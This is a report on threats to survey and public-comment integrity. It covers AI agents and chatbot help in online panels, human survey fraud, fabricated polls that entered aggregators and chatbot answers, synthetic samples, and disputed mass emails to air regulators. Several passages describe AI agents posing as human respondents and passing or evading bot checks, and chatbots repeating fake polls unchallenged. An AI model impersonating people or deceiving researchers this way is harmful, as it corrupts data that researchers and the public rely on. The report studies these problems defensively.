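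The last complaint also applies to the Prolific study, which depends on a detector that outsiders can't inspect. Gordon and Rothschild, who both signed the letter, worked on that study. Leib Litman, a cofounder of Prolific's rival CloudResearch, makes the argument about panels in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He compares Westwood's test to taking money from a piggy bank, and a real attack to taking it from a bank vault. Westwood replies in the same article that if a professor of government can build such an agent, so can organised groups that sell survey accounts. He accepts that the most common kind of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys.

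The evidence so far supports Rothschild and colleagues' claim that autonomous agents are uncommon on the better-run panels. Their optimism about keeping agents out depends on defences that only the companies have been able to examine fully.

### People who get help from a chatbot

AI-assisted responses are easier to find. In 2024, 34% of a sample of Prolific users told the sociologists Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero that they had used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024) reported the finding for Stanford's business school in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. Because the figure includes anyone who had ever done this, it doesn't show what share of answers came from a chatbot.

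Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the times of their messages to records of 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Where the two overlapped, a language model judged whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer. ChatGPT had done so at least once for 68% of the workers, but in only 1% of submissions. The share of workers is much higher because they had made nearly 1,750 submissions each on average, so a 1% rate comes to about 17 assisted submissions per worker. The researchers found no increase over the three years.

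The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the workers, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and leaving them out cut the overall rate to 0.4%. 40% of the assisted submissions involved only a single exchange with ChatGPT.

The 1% figure could be too low, because three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots whose records the researchers didn't have, and volunteers willing to share their chat histories may have had less to hide. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since only regular ChatGPT users took part.

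Self-reports are probably worse. Sehgal and colleagues asked a separate sample of Prolific workers, and 11% admitted ever using AI on a study. They also tried a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing themselves. Each respondent sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true. Some lists include the sensitive statement, and the difference in the average count gives the share of people for whom it is true. The resulting estimate was 14%, not reliably different from 11%. Yet 63% of the pool used ChatGPT weekly, and if those users behaved like the 408 workers, about 43% of the pool would have used it on a study at least once. Some of this gap may be because the 408 had long experience and so had many more opportunities to use it.

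Estimates from single studies are often much higher and depend heavily on the platform and the method. Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They suspected AI help, based on keystrokes and pasting, in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. They found no browser agents, which were not yet widely available. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reported "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions. The later version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, reports instead that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. People also copy text to translate it or save their work, so 45% is better read as an upper limit.

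Little discourages workers from using AI to complete surveys. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. Where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record, researchers paid for all 60 assisted submissions. Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers covers only open-ended text, but roughly half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed-format answers. Because a few workers produce most of the assisted submissions, combining signs of AI use from the same account across many studies should work better than judging each answer alone.

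Asking people not to use AI may help. When Xu and Malkin did so with 50 Prolific participants, they found no signs of AI use, though with so few people the improvement could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced AI use but made the data worse. One simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite suggests that AI assistance in 10% of responses would shrink a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. Westwood and Frederick's projection went in the opposite direction, so researchers can't correct for AI assistance by assuming it always weakens results.

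### The older problem of dishonest people

Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. In 2022, Webb and Tangney concluded that less than 3% of their MTurk responses came from humans. From 2018 to 2023, Litman's team investigated who was behind such accounts, according to the Association for Psychological Science. They showed problematic respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The respondents also said yes more often than no, which helps people qualify for studies, and guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. The researchers then interviewed suspected respondents by video.

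These were people in other countries pretending to be Americans for the money, and some accounts had changed hands on Facebook. Running several purchased accounts is a small Sybil attack, even without AI. Litman's company sells protection against such people, but Natalia Pinzón, who studies survey integrity at the University of California, Davis, and had no part in the Prolific study, told Retraction Watch that her work also suggests human fraud is the bigger problem. In Gordon and colleagues' comparison, the difference in human data quality between types of platform was several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help. But Litman's evidence ends before agents could take surveys cheaply, so it can't show whether human fraud is still the bigger problem.

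*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tested three methods for removing bogus respondents on 11,114 Americans from an opt-in source. Bogus respondents make no effort to answer truthfully and want only the reward. Trap questions asked about things that were almost certainly untrue, and 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station. CloudResearch's prescreening service looked for careless answers, text pasted in by software and signs of a disguised device. Mercer also tried to match each respondent's name and address to a national file of registered voters.

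| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of the option shown first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

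Trap questions achieved about as much as prescreening while discarding far fewer people. Matching to the voter file made two of the error measures worse. The half of respondents who refused to give their details were more reliable. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Some bogus respondents supplied details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) warn in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on Zhang's audit, that strict identity checks will drive away people with reason to avoid a registry. Pew's result suggests that a poll can lose good respondents this way even when the check requires only a name and address.

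All three methods moved the presidential result further from the truth, since Trump won by about two points. Genuine respondents in the sample leaned too far towards Harris, and the unscreened poll came closest only because bogus respondents happened to offset this by claiming to have voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, bogus respondents favoured Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer plausibly suggests that they name whoever won.

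Pew published this in August 2026 but collected the data between 14 and 19 November 2024. It used the language model GPT-4o to sort the written answers, and the model classed 1% as probable AI. Mercer notes that these answers had a distinct style that was fairly easy to spot, and that subtler cases may have gone undetected. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well the methods would work against current agents. Trap questions were good at catching people who say yes to everything, but Westwood's personas would probably have passed them all, since they never claimed to have visited the moon.

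Surveys that recruit through a public link have no panel history to check respondents against. In September 2025, podiatry researchers in Western Australia publicised a questionnaire on social media and through professional groups, expecting about 60 responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* reports that they had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 after a sudden jump in the fourth. They suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. Even if simple scripts were responsible instead, genuine respondents had become a small minority within days.

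### When people let an agent answer for them

Testing for fake respondents is harder when a genuine panel member hands the questionnaire to an AI agent. The essay *Who Answered This Survey?* describes a hypothetical store manager who is tired, starts a survey for $2.50, reaches an open question about the country's biggest problem and tells his browser's AI agent to finish. He exists, lives where he says he does and has one account, so he is not a fake participant and will pass identity checks. But the agent has produced most of his answers, and it may have no information about what he thinks.

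AI use is also harder to detect when a person and an agent answer a survey together. OpenAI's browser agent, Atlas, failed a test in every run of Zhang and colleagues' survey when it worked alone but in only two-thirds of runs when a person helped, though a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered the second figure. Xu and Malkin found that commercial agents often admitted to being AI when asked and refused surveys meant for people. A question addressed to the agent could therefore catch someone who uses one, unless they have told it to lie.

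Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that an agent can discuss a shampoo fluently without ever having used it. They suggest watching the whole sample as well as each respondent, because agents running on similar models give similar answers. As more people have agents answer for them, the answers should become less varied and the effective number of voices should fall, even if each answer looks normal on its own.

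The essay's author sees delegation mostly as a sign of a badly designed survey. If someone seems to be using an agent, the survey could ask for two or three words instead of a paragraph, or for a fifteen-second spoken reply, which is less work and harder to hand over. Some respondents may prefer to delegate openly. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 69% of Prolific respondents said they would be likely to join a panel combining people with AI, compared with 83% for an ordinary one. Pollsters would still need to find out how often an agent's answer matches the one its owner would have given. The essay's author considers such a match unproven, even for agents with access to a person's chat history and earlier survey answers.

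## Fabricated polls and synthetic samples in 2026

In 2026 two American firms, Median Strategies and Wedgewood Polls, invented election polls and presented them as surveys of voters. Checks on respondents are useless against this kind of fraud because there are no respondents to check. In Westwood's scenario, an attacker would have to get about 17 fake respondents past a panel company to reverse a close poll, whereas Median needed only a website to claim 560 respondents in Los Angeles.

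### Median Strategies

Median released at least three polls in August 2026. One had Nevada's Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, ahead in his race. Another had Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass nearly 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. A third had Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). Hong's lead would not have looked strange before the vote, because other polls also had Crowley far behind.

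The Los Angeles release looked in some ways like a real poll. Median claimed to have surveyed 560 voters between 30 July and 5 August, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, according to *Mysterious Polling Firm Closes After Releasing Fake Poll Results* (2026). That margin is correct for 560 people, but anyone can calculate it from the sample size. NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’* describes several warning signs. The release was three pages long with one sentence on methods, and Median had 21 followers on X. The release also reported that 85.23% of those who had voted for Spencer Pratt, a Republican, in the first round would now back Bass. That figure would match 75 out of 88 people, but a group that small has a margin of error of about 7 points, which makes the decimals meaningless.

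The California Post and several local television and radio stations reported the poll, and Bass's campaign promoted it on X. In LAist's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor’s campaign*, her spokesman says the campaign had read Median's memo and thought the poll was legitimate because several outlets had covered it. But the outlets were all repeating Median, so the campaign was counting one source several times.

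Noah Goldberg, a Los Angeles Times reporter, kept asking Median questions, and on 17 August it admitted that the results were fake. The Guardian then used Median's website registration records to trace Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old graduate, who said he had acted alone to see whether fake polls would spread. FiftyPlusOne, a website that collects and averages polls, doubts this explanation and suggests that Median may have invented the "social experiment" as an excuse after several organisations asked about its methods.

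FiftyPlusOne and the New York Times had both kept Median out of their databases. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that both noticed Median had not named the people running it, and that neither got a reply to its questions. FiftyPlusOne's head of research, Mary Radcliffe, also asked which voter file Median had used and which company had done part of the fieldwork. She acknowledged that Median might have been included if it had come up with plausible answers.

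### Wedgewood Polls

In *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026), FiftyPlusOne says it asked who ran Wedgewood, received two names, and independently confirmed that one of them had worked in polling. It also reviewed Wedgewood's methodology statement in detail. Pollsters often leave an established firm and pay for a few surveys themselves to build a reputation, so nothing about Wedgewood seemed unusual.

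Its first poll, of a Senate primary in Louisiana, appeared in June. Over the next four months its numbers entered the databases of the New York Times, FiftyPlusOne, VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ. CBS News, NewsNation and The Hill used averages that included them, according to *The Polling Pretenders* (LoGiurato, 2026). In an average of five equally weighted polls, a fabricated poll shifts the result by a fifth of its own error. In an average of two, it shifts the result by half its error.

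On 15 October Wedgewood gave FiftyPlusOne raw survey data that turned out to be fraudulent. FiftyPlusOne spent about $900 proving the fraud, and on 20 October it asked Wedgewood for comment. Wedgewood instead published a statement admitting that it had no "real data behind the vast majority of our releases". *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that Wedgewood called the polls an "experimental project" meant to expose the industry's "vulnerabilities". Decision Desk HQ then removed 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages.

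Wedgewood also accused the aggregators of failing to vet it, which Radcliffe and colleagues deny. They have a reputation to protect, but their account is specific. If it is accurate, a careful fraud can get past checks of a pollster's credentials and stated methods.

### Signs of invention in the data

People who make up numbers tend to make them too regular. Suppose a firm repeatedly polls 100 people from an evenly divided group. Chance will typically put each result about 5 points away from 50%, but someone inventing believable figures may vary them by only one or two. In 2010 outside analysts found a stranger pattern in the work of Research 2000, which polled for the left-leaning blog Daily Kos. Its percentages for men and for women were almost always both even or both odd, which should happen only about half the time. Daily Kos called the polls fraudulent.

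Raw data, with one row for each respondent, allow more checks. An investigator can look for copied rows, interviews at impossible hours and combinations of answers that real people rarely give. If the pollster claims to have drawn names from a voter file, the investigator can also check whether the respondents are in it. Language models weaken some of these tests, since Westwood's personas gave consistent answers from page to page. Confirmation from the company that supposedly did the interviews would be harder to fake.

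None of this would necessarily catch a pollster who interviews real people and then changes their answers. In August 2026 FiftyPlusOne banned The Public Sentiment Institute, which had admitted, in a review of why its polls had missed, that it did this in Florida's primary for governor. The firm thought that Jay Collins's support, in the twenties, was too high, so it reassigned some of his supporters to James Fishback, whose campaign had paid it $1,575 in June. According to Morris (2026), Collins finished in the mid-twenties and Fishback got 10%, so the original data were about right.

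It is unknown whether a language model produced any of Median's or Wedgewood's data. Prakash said he used AI to build Median's website, according to Berkemeyer's *Meet The Fraud Pollster Who Boosted Socialist With Fake Stats*. The article's subheading claims that he created the whole operation with AI, but none of his quoted remarks are about how he made the numbers. AAPOR (2026), the pollsters' association, says only that the responses were "simply made up". Morris is probably right that AI tools make it trivial to fabricate a poll's paperwork and detailed tables. But a person could have typed Median's three pages by hand, so the hoax is not evidence that AI was necessary.

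### Betting prices

Many people suspected that Median wanted to move prices on prediction markets. Peoples and colleagues found no visible market reaction to the Wisconsin and Nevada polls. In Los Angeles, a contract on the Kalshi exchange that paid $1 if Bass won rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes. On Polymarket, about twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour within six minutes of her campaign's post. A typical trade that week had been under $10, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the buyers may have believed the poll.

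The American Prospect reports that Polymarket's price for Bass was 61 cents the day before the release and peaked at 70 cents on the morning of 17 August, before the exposure. Other news could explain some of that rise. The magazine found one $6,000 bet on Bass but no clear sign that a large trader had profited. At 61 cents, $6,000 buys about 9,800 contracts. Selling them all at 70 cents would have made a profit of about $885, if a market this thin had enough buyers.

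Prakash denies that anyone bet on the races. In Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), unnamed sources say that Kalshi found no trades by him on those races and that he does not appear to have a Polymarket account. But Polymarket's overseas site allows anonymous trading, so these findings don't rule out a profit. Kalshi's spokesman argues that the small reaction shows markets filter out misinformation. In Wisconsin, however, Kalshi's traders did no better than the polls, since they had also considered Crowley a long shot.

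Wedgewood did take in money, because donors paid it to conduct crowdfunded polls. Whether anybody traded on those polls is unknown.

### Wedgewood's numbers in chatbot answers

Chatbots quoted Wedgewood's polls when asked about the midterm elections. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a project that put common voter questions about 63 races to seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and ordinary Google search. Of 151,872 answers between 24 July and 20 October, 869 (0.6%) quoted a Wedgewood poll, and all of these concerned the same 15 races. If the project collected equal numbers of answers for every race, the rate in those 15 was about 2.4%.

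None of the services cited Wedgewood's own website. Most of the 869 answers cited tables on aggregator sites, mainly 270toWin (481 answers) and Pollsmax (465), and 97 cited FiftyPlusOne. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented Wedgewood's poll as the latest survey, and the researchers found none that questioned the pollster.

Copilot accounted for 298 of the answers, ChatGPT for 258, Claude for 147 and Gemini for 13. Calculating error rates would also require the total number of answers from each service. The data end on the day Wedgewood confessed, so they can't show how quickly chatbots drop a poll after its retraction. Until then, the chatbots were relying on tables that professional poll-watchers had also accepted. A voter who checked a newspaper's average against a chatbot could have found Wedgewood's figure in both and taken that for independent confirmation.

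### Polls that openly use no people

Like Median, a synthetic sample has no human respondents, but its makers say so, and the model that answers the questions may have learned something about public opinion. The main attraction is cost. Only about 0.5–2% of Americans now complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*). Gallup has begun to study synthetic respondents, and other companies have launched products based on them. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center describes how politicians might ask a chatbot what people think instead of waiting for a survey, but warns that the quality of the information could suffer.

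Pew Research Center does not use AI in place of respondents. In September 2026 it published a test of whether synthetic samples can reproduce the results of high-quality polls, and concluded "not really". Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

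Verasight, which sells access to a panel of human respondents, ran four tests of synthetic ones. It benefits if synthetic respondents fail, and it measured their errors against its own panel's answers, which also contain errors. In the first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), several OpenAI models received the age, sex, race, education, income, region and politics of 1,500 real respondents and predicted how each would answer. On Donald Trump's approval rating, the best model, GPT-4o-mini, was off by an average of 4 percentage points per answer, and the worst by 23. Even GPT-4o-mini predicted that 85% of Black respondents would disapprove of Trump, when 70% did. It also wrongly predicted that about a fifth of the people who disapproved of him would approve.

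The exaggeration may be partly due to the instructions, which were to give the most likely answer for each person. If 70% of a group approve of something and a model picks the most likely answer for every member, the result is 100% approval.

In the second test, giving the models more information about each person did not consistently improve the results. The third test covered 52 questions, most of them not about politics, and the average error was 14.5 points. For the fourth, Morris and colleagues built the best system they could. They took 1,000 people from census data, predicted their politics from about 15,000 Verasight interviews, and had GPT-5.4 estimate how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 questions.

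The average error was 6.6 points. The system was off by only 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress and 2.1 on Trump's approval, about as close as a genuine poll of the same size. It was off by 11.0 points on the federal budget and 12.8 on whether people had heard about events in Venezuela that happened after the model was trained. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 synthetic people reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the errors came from the method rather than chance.

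A fabricated poll on a familiar question could therefore look accurate, so comparing it with other polls may not expose it. This accuracy also costs more than it seems to, as Morris and colleagues estimate that the 15,000 real interviews their system relies on would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

The fourth test's errors on party groups were the opposite of the exaggeration in the first test and in Pew's study. Synthetic Democrats were not Democratic enough and synthetic Republicans not Republican enough, with errors of 13.8 and 11.7 points. The language model may not be the only cause. Morris and colleagues used separate statistical models to predict each person's party, ideology and past vote, which could have produced too many Democrats who had voted for Trump. That would blur differences between parties but not differences by race or education, which fits their finding that the problem was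 specific to party. Pollsters can't correct for a bias whose direction depends on how they built the sample.

The case for synthetic respondents is stronger when they are used to pilot questionnaires, because a pilot does not need accurate percentages. A researcher can run a draft through thousands of simulated people overnight to find pages that lead nowhere, missing answer options or mistakes in the analysis code. Morris lists questionnaire testing among the method's promises and accepts that fake data can help find bugs. Synthetic respondents are less likely to reveal that people don't understand a question. When Verasight asked about limiting local zoning rules, 29% of real respondents said they didn't know or weren't sure, but none of the synthetic ones did.

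## Disputed public comments on clean air rules in Southern California

Median and Wedgewood could invent voters because pollsters don't publish their respondents' names. But a comment to a regulator usually carries a name and an email address, so an official who doubts it can write back to check whether that person sent it. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, did this after it received more than 20,000 emails opposing two proposed rules. Only five people answered, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails. Nobody has established that AI wrote the emails, or how many were sent without the named person's consent, although the case became known as one in which AI-written comments defeated a clean air rule.

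### The rules and the campaign

Proposed Rules 1111 and 1121 covered gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit the nitrogen oxides that help form smog. The rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for zero-emission models such as electric heat pumps, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and added fees to gas models. People could still have bought gas heaters, although opponents often called the rules a ban. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

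The opponents included the Southern California Gas Company, several associations of estate agents, and local chambers of commerce. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran an email campaign against the rules through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the gas company's parent, Sempra. He has not said who paid for the campaign, and there is no public evidence that Sempra did.

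Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described their work in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger says the company approached over half a million people from its "database of advocates" to get more than 20,000 messages. Klink says they ran a second round because the district amended the rules halfway through, and that it produced three times as many emails as the first, which would mean about 5,000 and then 15,000. Some people presumably wrote in both rounds, so at most about 4% of those approached took part.

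Even the total of 20,000 messages is hard to interpret. South Coast AQMD's online list of comments has about 850 letters in batches marked as opposition and about 25 in batches marked as support, plus letters listed under their authors' names. Klink's campaign encouraged people to write directly to board members, which may be why most of the emails aren't on the list. The total may also count an email addressed to all 13 voting board members as 13 messages, in which case it could represent as few as about 1,500 letters.

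On 6 June 2025 the board voted 7–5 against the rules and sent them back to a committee. The Los Angeles Times published its investigation of the emails in February 2026, and Government Technology also ran the article, under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

### What five replies can establish

The district's cybersecurity team asked a small group of the listed commenters whether they had sent an email or authorised somebody else to send one. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* gives the number contacted as 172, and Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* gives it as about 175. Five people replied, and two of them confirmed their emails. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the state's air board, later wrote that "a majority of respondents" had disowned the comments, which is accurate but refers to three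 people out of five.

The five people who replied were not a random sample of everyone named on the emails, because another 167 either ignored the question or never saw it. The replies establish only that between 3 and 170 of these 172 people (2% to 99%) had not written. Even if the five had been a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of everyone named who had not written would run from 15% to 95%.

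People who had not written may also have been much more likely to reply. If only 17 of the 172 emails (10%) were unauthorised, three denials from those 17 people and two confirmations from the other 155 would mean that people who hadn't written replied about 14 times as often as those who had. This is a large difference, but people who learn that a stranger has used their name have a much stronger reason to answer than people who sent an email months ago. They might also have never heard of the rules and deleted the district's message as spam, and nobody knows which effect was stronger.

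The district contacted enough people. If it had chosen 172 at random and all of them had answered, the margin of error would have been about 7 points. It would have learned more than it did by choosing 50 people at random and telephoning them until 45 had answered. If 27 of the 45 had denied writing their comments, the share among all 50 would have been between 54% and 64%, before allowing for sampling error.

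If even one of the three people is right, somebody emailed a regulator in a resident's name without that person's knowledge, which is enough to justify a closer look. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, and all four said they had not sent anything, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had supported the rules, and it's unclear how many people the campaigner tried to reach. The district decided that it had too few replies to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

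### Whether AI wrote the emails

CiviClick's own publicity made this easy to believe. Its website offers "artificial intelligence message assistance", and in the sponsored interview Clevinger contrasts the campaign's "personalized 1-to-1 messages" with the form letters that other platforms send. The company told Fast Company that users answer questions about an issue, such as how a tax increase would affect their household budget, and the software turns the answers into an email. CiviClick also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign, so AI could have helped to choose the half-million people without writing any of the comments.

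Clevinger has since told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI to write messages in this campaign. Dylan Plummer, a campaigner at the Sierra Club, is "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district's staff examined the language and metadata of the emails and found them suspicious, but did not conclude that AI had written them. The Los Angeles Times had reported from the start that it was unclear how the campaign used AI. Government Technology nonetheless called the comments AI-generated in its headline, as did the Sierra Club in a press release that CleanTechnica republished as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*.

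Reading the emails more closely would probably not settle the matter. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested whether people could recognise machine-written comments on a real proposal. Idaho had asked the federal government to let it attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on comments about similar proposals and used a program to submit 1,001 of the model's comments to the federal website. These made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments received. Weiss then withdrew them so that they would not affect the decision.

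Weiss also asked 108 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify some of the comments as human or machine-written. They classified the machine's comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. He had first trained the workers and tested them on more obvious examples, so carelessness is a less likely explanation for the result. GPT-2 was far weaker than the models available to an advocacy company in 2025, so readers would be unlikely to do better now. Weiss published the study as *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*.

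An email sent in a resident's name without asking them counts as a fake participant, even if a human wrote every word. An email that a resident read and sent after answering a few questions for the draft is an AI-assisted response from a real person.

### Whether the named people agreed

CiviClick denies that it sent any email without consent. Takemura describes two oddities that the district found, but neither is good evidence about consent. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted, which suggests that nobody checked who was receiving the message. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, which might only mean that the platform was sending mail for its users.

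A dispute in North Carolina suggests how a company could believe it had consent while the named person honestly denied it. In July 2025 the commissioners of Forsyth County began receiving near-identical emails supporting a gas pipeline that Williams Companies wanted to expand. Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, reports that one commissioner, Dan Besse, counted 1,000 to 1,500 of them, some sent at three in the morning. When Besse and the board's chair, Don Martin, replied to some of the senders, people answered that they had never heard of the pipeline and asked why a commissioner was writing to them. Besse recalled in Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025) that no sender had thanked him for replying, which he found unusual.

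Williams used CiviClick for these emails, and its representatives gave conflicting explanations. An unnamed spokesperson said that residents had sent the messages themselves from a web page and that some might have forgotten doing so. But Mike Atchie, who handles the company's community relations, told the commissioners that people had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure", and he did not confirm that each of them had agreed to the message about this pipeline. Under such an arrangement, a resident might tick a box in favour of reliable energy and, months later, be named as the author of a letter about a pipeline. The company would have a record of consent even though the resident could truthfully deny writing the letter.

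Clevinger's accounts of his company's role also differ. When asked about North Carolina, he told Soraghan that CiviClick "does not run campaigns for anyone" and only provides a platform. In the interview about California, he said "we conducted aggressive omni-channel outreach" and took credit for the targeting, the data and the result. Both accounts can be true of different contracts, but in California at least, the company seems to have been involved closely enough to know how it obtained consent.

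The evidence from the San Francisco Bay Area is somewhat stronger. The Bay Area Council, a business group, hired Speak4, a company that also advertises its use of AI, to run a platform for emailing the regional air district's board. The emails asked for a new study of economic effects before the district adopted any new rule. A watchdog group obtained 85 of them through a public records request, according to *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities*, another Sierra Club release republished by CleanTechnica. In March 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that ten people named on the emails denied sending them or agreeing to the use of their names.

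Ten out of 85 is 12%. Because the total is known, this is a minimum share for that batch, provided that the ten remember correctly. A reader forwarded the Chronicle's article to the local rail agency, which is a member of the council. Both her letter and the article appear in Caltrain's *JPB Board of Directors Meeting of April 2, 2026* (2026). According to her letter, which is hostile to the council, the council responded that these residents were mistaken. As in Southern California, nobody has established whether AI wrote the messages.

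The largest known case of identity misuse in public comments did not involve language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. In a 2021 report, New York attorney general Letitia James found that about 18 million were fake. She attributed 8.5 million to a campaign for repeal funded by broadband companies, 7.7 million to a college student who supported net neutrality, and 1.6 million to a source that investigators could not identify.

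The student used software to invent names and addresses, so most of those supposed authors did not exist. The broadband campaign used real people's names. It had hired lead generators, firms that offer consumers rewards such as gift cards for signing up to something, and most of these firms made up people's consent instead of asking for it. James fined several of them but did not find that the broadband companies had known about the fraud. Klink says CiviClick guaranteed its results in California. Promising a number of letters can create a similar temptation to make up consent, but it is not evidence that anyone at CiviClick did so.

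James's investigators could reach a firm conclusion because they had legal powers to obtain the companies' records. The equivalent in California would be CiviClick's record of each email, including when the resident agreed, the internet address used, and the text on the screen at the time. Checking a few hundred of these records with the people named in them would reveal far more than the district's five replies. Williams suggested that CiviClick could supply contact details for every sender in North Carolina. Clevinger did not respond when Soraghan asked him about this.

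### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments, so 20,000 would have been hard to ignore. In Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026), Evan George of the University of California, Los Angeles, who watched the meeting online, recalls that many members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, who voted no, said some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town". The vote was 7–5 against, so one switched vote would have produced a tie and two would have reversed the result.

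In the sponsored interview, which is an advertisement for CiviClick, Klink says the platform made "the ultimate difference", but he also wrongly describes one of the rules as being about air conditioners. He was more modest in his statement to the Los Angeles Times, calling the emails an important part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. In the weeks before the vote, a federal prosecutor had also warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting to comment in person or online, and many of them objected to the cost. George believed that all of these speakers were real.

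Any of these pressures could have changed one or two votes. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Takemura quotes a board member who changed position because of the emails, and the district's spokeswoman could not comment on whether they had any effect. The claim that the emails defeated the rules is unproven, but they plausibly mattered, since members who had already heard from mayors and businesses could have taken the emails as a sign that ordinary residents agreed.

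Similar campaigns failed elsewhere. In Forsyth County, Besse had doubted he could get four of the board's seven votes for a resolution critical of the pipeline. After weeks of emails, the board's four Republicans and three Democrats passed one unanimously. The resolution was about safety, the environment and electricity prices, but Martin said the emails had struck people as dishonest and made them wonder what else the company was telling them. Evergreen Action, a group that supports the Bay Area's water heater rule, said in its statement *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026) that the board there moved ahead with the rule in May 2026.

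In the other two cases, the denials came out before the board voted. In Southern California, they became public eight months after the vote. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense if emails swayed officials unless they already suspected them. If so, a quick check before a vote would be more useful than a thorough one a year later.

Even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, a board that treated them as a poll of the public would have been misled. CiviClick picked people it expected to agree, and at least 96% of them did not write. The senders made up at most about one in 850 of the district's residents.

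### Calls for an investigation

In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate whether CiviClick and others had committed fraud. After the Chronicle's article, they made a similar request about the Bay Area emails. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun, and no later status has been confirmed. Days after that report, 22 state and local elected officials called on Bonta and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns.

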